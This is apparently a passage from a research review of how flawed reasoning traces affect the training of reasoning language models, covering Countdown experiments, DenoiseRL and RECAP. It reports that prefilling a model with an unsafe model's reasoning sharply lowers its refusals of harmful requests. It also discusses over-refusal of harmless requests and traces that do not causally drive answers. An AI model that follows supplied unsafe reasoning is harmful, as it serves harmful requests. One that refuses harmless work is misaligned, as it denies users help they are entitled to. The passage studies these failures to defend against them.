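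After this preparation, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Training examples with only wrong solutions worked as well as those with correct ones, as long as they showed the same behaviors. Llama stayed at about 30 to 35% when the traces were empty or filled with placeholder tokens to match the length of the real ones, so the extra tokens alone did not explain the gain. When Llama had been trained on all four behaviors, reinforcement learning made it backtrack and check more but set fewer subgoals and work backwards less.

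The solutions labeled wrong were probably less flawed than that label suggests. A failed Countdown trace can contain correct arithmetic and correctly reject every result that misses the target. The experiment therefore shows that the final answer mattered little, but not that the checks could also have been wrong without changing the outcome. A harsher test would use traces with incorrect checks, which accept results that miss the target and reject those that hit it. Because every set included backtracking, the experiment also can't show whether checking alone would have been enough.

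In a second experiment with a better control, Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text, which another model had rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama matched Qwen after reinforcement learning on Countdown when the text was rich in the four behaviors. It showed only limited improvement when the text had few of them, although that text had the same format and also contained mathematical reasoning.

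### Form or behavior

Simple sums without any checking prepared OLMo for GRPO, while traces without useful content did not help Llama. This apparent disagreement between the two studies comes partly from their different controls. Even a wrong sum shows the model how to take numbers from the question, write a calculation and copy the result into the answer. A trace of placeholders shows none of this and may make the model less likely to write useful steps. Training on empty traces also stopped Qwen from exploring the behaviors it already had.

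The tasks also require different skills. A school word problem usually has a direct solution, and OLMo could already find it in some of its attempts. In Countdown, the first attempt often fails, so a model that never tries again produces few correct solutions for reinforcement learning to reinforce. Cai and colleagues' Countdown results fit this explanation. Their solutions without a backtrack were consistent in form and contained no mistakes, but they prepared models much less well than solutions with a backtrack did.

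Their Sudoku runs are an even clearer example. The model received a reward of 0.1 for using the required format and another 0.9 for the right answer. Without fine-tuning on traces, the reward levelled off at 0.1 because the model had learned the format but could not solve the puzzles.

Form-only traces may also have worked because they preserved the link between question and trace. Cai and colleagues believe that their shuffled traces, which broke this link, led the model to memorise false pairings that reinforcement learning could not undo. The comparison with form-only traces is loose, because eight updates on simple sums give a model little chance to memorise anything.

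Recovered accuracy also doesn't mean that a model uses its trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a trace off after each of its T tokens and measured how probable the model's final answer was at that point. They defined the trace's causal importance as

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability of the answer after k tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. A value near zero means the model's answer was already set before it wrote the trace.

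Reinforcement learning on 40 puzzle tasks generally raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, but causal importance fell on 19 of them. Yu and colleagues then chose eight tasks on which causal importance was close to zero and fine-tuned the model on traces by o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, before reinforcement learning. With 64 traces, causal importance after reinforcement learning rose from about 0.05 to 0.4. Accuracy also improved with more traces, from about 30% to as much as 63%. On these tasks, demonstrations seem to have taught the model something that reward alone did not. But the researchers did not try flawed traces, so rough or partly wrong demonstrations might have worked too.

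### Starting from someone else's mistake

Researchers can also use flawed traces directly in reinforcement learning. In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave a model the beginning of a wrong solution and rewarded it for reaching the right answer from there. They masked this beginning, so the model learned only from its own continuation.

The wrong solutions came from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a weaker model than the two the researchers trained, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. One problem is to add up all possible enrolments of a school that has between 150 and 200 students, given that removing one student leaves a number divisible by six. The given solution correctly writes the number as 6k + 1, but then treats 103 as lying between 150 and 200 and adds only 193 and 199. The trained model kept the formula, worked out that k runs from 25 to 33, and found all nine numbers, which sum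 to 1,575.

A long stretch of faulty reasoning makes recovery harder, so the method adjusts its length for each problem. If a is the share of 16 attempts that succeed, the fraction ρ of the wrong solution shown next time is

ρ′ = ρ + 0.2 · (a − 0.75)

with limits at 0 and 0.5. If all 16 attempts succeed, the model sees an additional 5% of the wrong solution. If only four succeed, it sees 10% less.

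The table gives the average accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model on four sets of mathematics problems and BBEH, a set of hard general reasoning tasks.

| Text before the model's own reasoning | Accuracy after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.6 |
| Beginning of the weak model's right solutions | 36.6 |
| Random tokens | 40.5 |
| Beginning of its own wrong solutions from before training | 40.7 |
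| First fifth of the weak model's wrong solutions | 40.1 |
| Weak model's wrong solutions, length adjusted | 42.2 |

With the same method, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 43.0% to 44.9%. These gains are modest, and three of the mathematics tests have only 30 or 40 problems each. Exposure to mistakes explains at most part of the improvement. Showing a fixed fifth of each wrong solution added only half a point to ordinary GRPO, less than random tokens did, and most of the gain appeared only when the difficulty followed the model's progress. The trained model also wrote 1,843 tokens per response during training instead of 974, so additional computation may have contributed.

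Xu and colleagues interpret the drop with correct solutions as evidence that recovery matters more than the presence of given text. A correct beginning may leave the model less to work out. But if this comparison used the same rule for adjusting the length of the given text, the rule would have had the opposite of its intended effect, because success would have revealed more of a correct solution and made an easy problem even easier.

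The model's own mistakes initially misled it more than the weak model's did. Over the whole run, they lowered its accuracy by an average of 14.9 points relative to ordinary attempts, compared with 6.9 for the weak model's mistakes and 1.9 for random tokens. This agrees with the earlier finding that models recognise inserted errors more easily than natural ones. But the effect of its own old mistakes faded faster as training continued, and the weak model's mistakes became harder than its own. That may be why the weak model's mistakes were more useful in the end.

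The method worked better on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where the given part consists of a weak model's actions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 88.1% of tasks in unfamiliar surroundings after this training and 79.9% after ordinary GRPO. In familiar surroundings, it completed 96.3% and 80.7%, respectively.

### Unsafe and over-cautious reasoning

The beginning of a trace can also determine whether a model refuses a harmful request. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and had the other four continue from them. Their average share of safe responses fell from 58% to 37%. Reasoning from the safest model raised the average of the other four from 44% to 64%.

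Their training method, RECAP, uses two kinds of flawed beginnings. Harmful requests come with reasoning that leans towards compliance, and harmless ones with reasoning that leans towards refusal. The model earns a high reward only if it overrides this reasoning and responds appropriately. As in *DenoiseRL*, the model does not learn to produce the flawed beginnings. Of the 5,000 training prompts, 3,000 were mathematics problems without flawed beginnings.

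The table compares RECAP with DAPO, the GRPO variant it builds on. It shows the percentage of responses that were safe (for harmful requests) or helpful (for harmless requests), averaged over three runs.

| Test | Llama-8B, DAPO | Llama-8B, RECAP | Qwen-14B, DAPO | Qwen-14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Harmful requests with unsafe reasoning supplied | 79.2 | 98.7 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
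| Disguised harmful requests | 72.9 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Harmless requests that may look harmful | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| MATH500 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

The tests in the second row are close to what the models practised, so a large gain is unsurprising. The third row is more informative because its tests supplied no reasoning, yet the models still became much safer. The smaller model also refused fewer harmless requests, so it had not simply become more cautious.

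In further tests on the smaller model, Peng and colleagues got the best balance of safety and helpfulness when half of the harmful prompts had flawed beginnings. When all of them did, safety was lower than with smaller shares, apparently because the model never practised starting its own reasoning. Longer beginnings helped up to 500 words, but at 700 both safety and helpfulness declined. As in *DenoiseRL*, sound beginnings gave worse results than none, and the model could again earn its reward by continuing good reasoning without learning to correct bad reasoning.

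Recovery from flawed reasoning is probably easier to learn for safety than for mathematics. In safety, a model can often tell from the request that the supplied reasoning is wrong, whereas in mathematics it may have to solve the problem first. Peng and colleagues also point out that many lines of reasoning can lead to a right or wrong solution in mathematics, which makes it harder to choose useful mistakes.

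In both methods, the supplied reasoning always leads in the wrong direction, so a model might also learn to abandon any beginning it did not write, even a sound one. Researchers could test for this by giving the trained models sound partial traces and measuring how often the models discard them.
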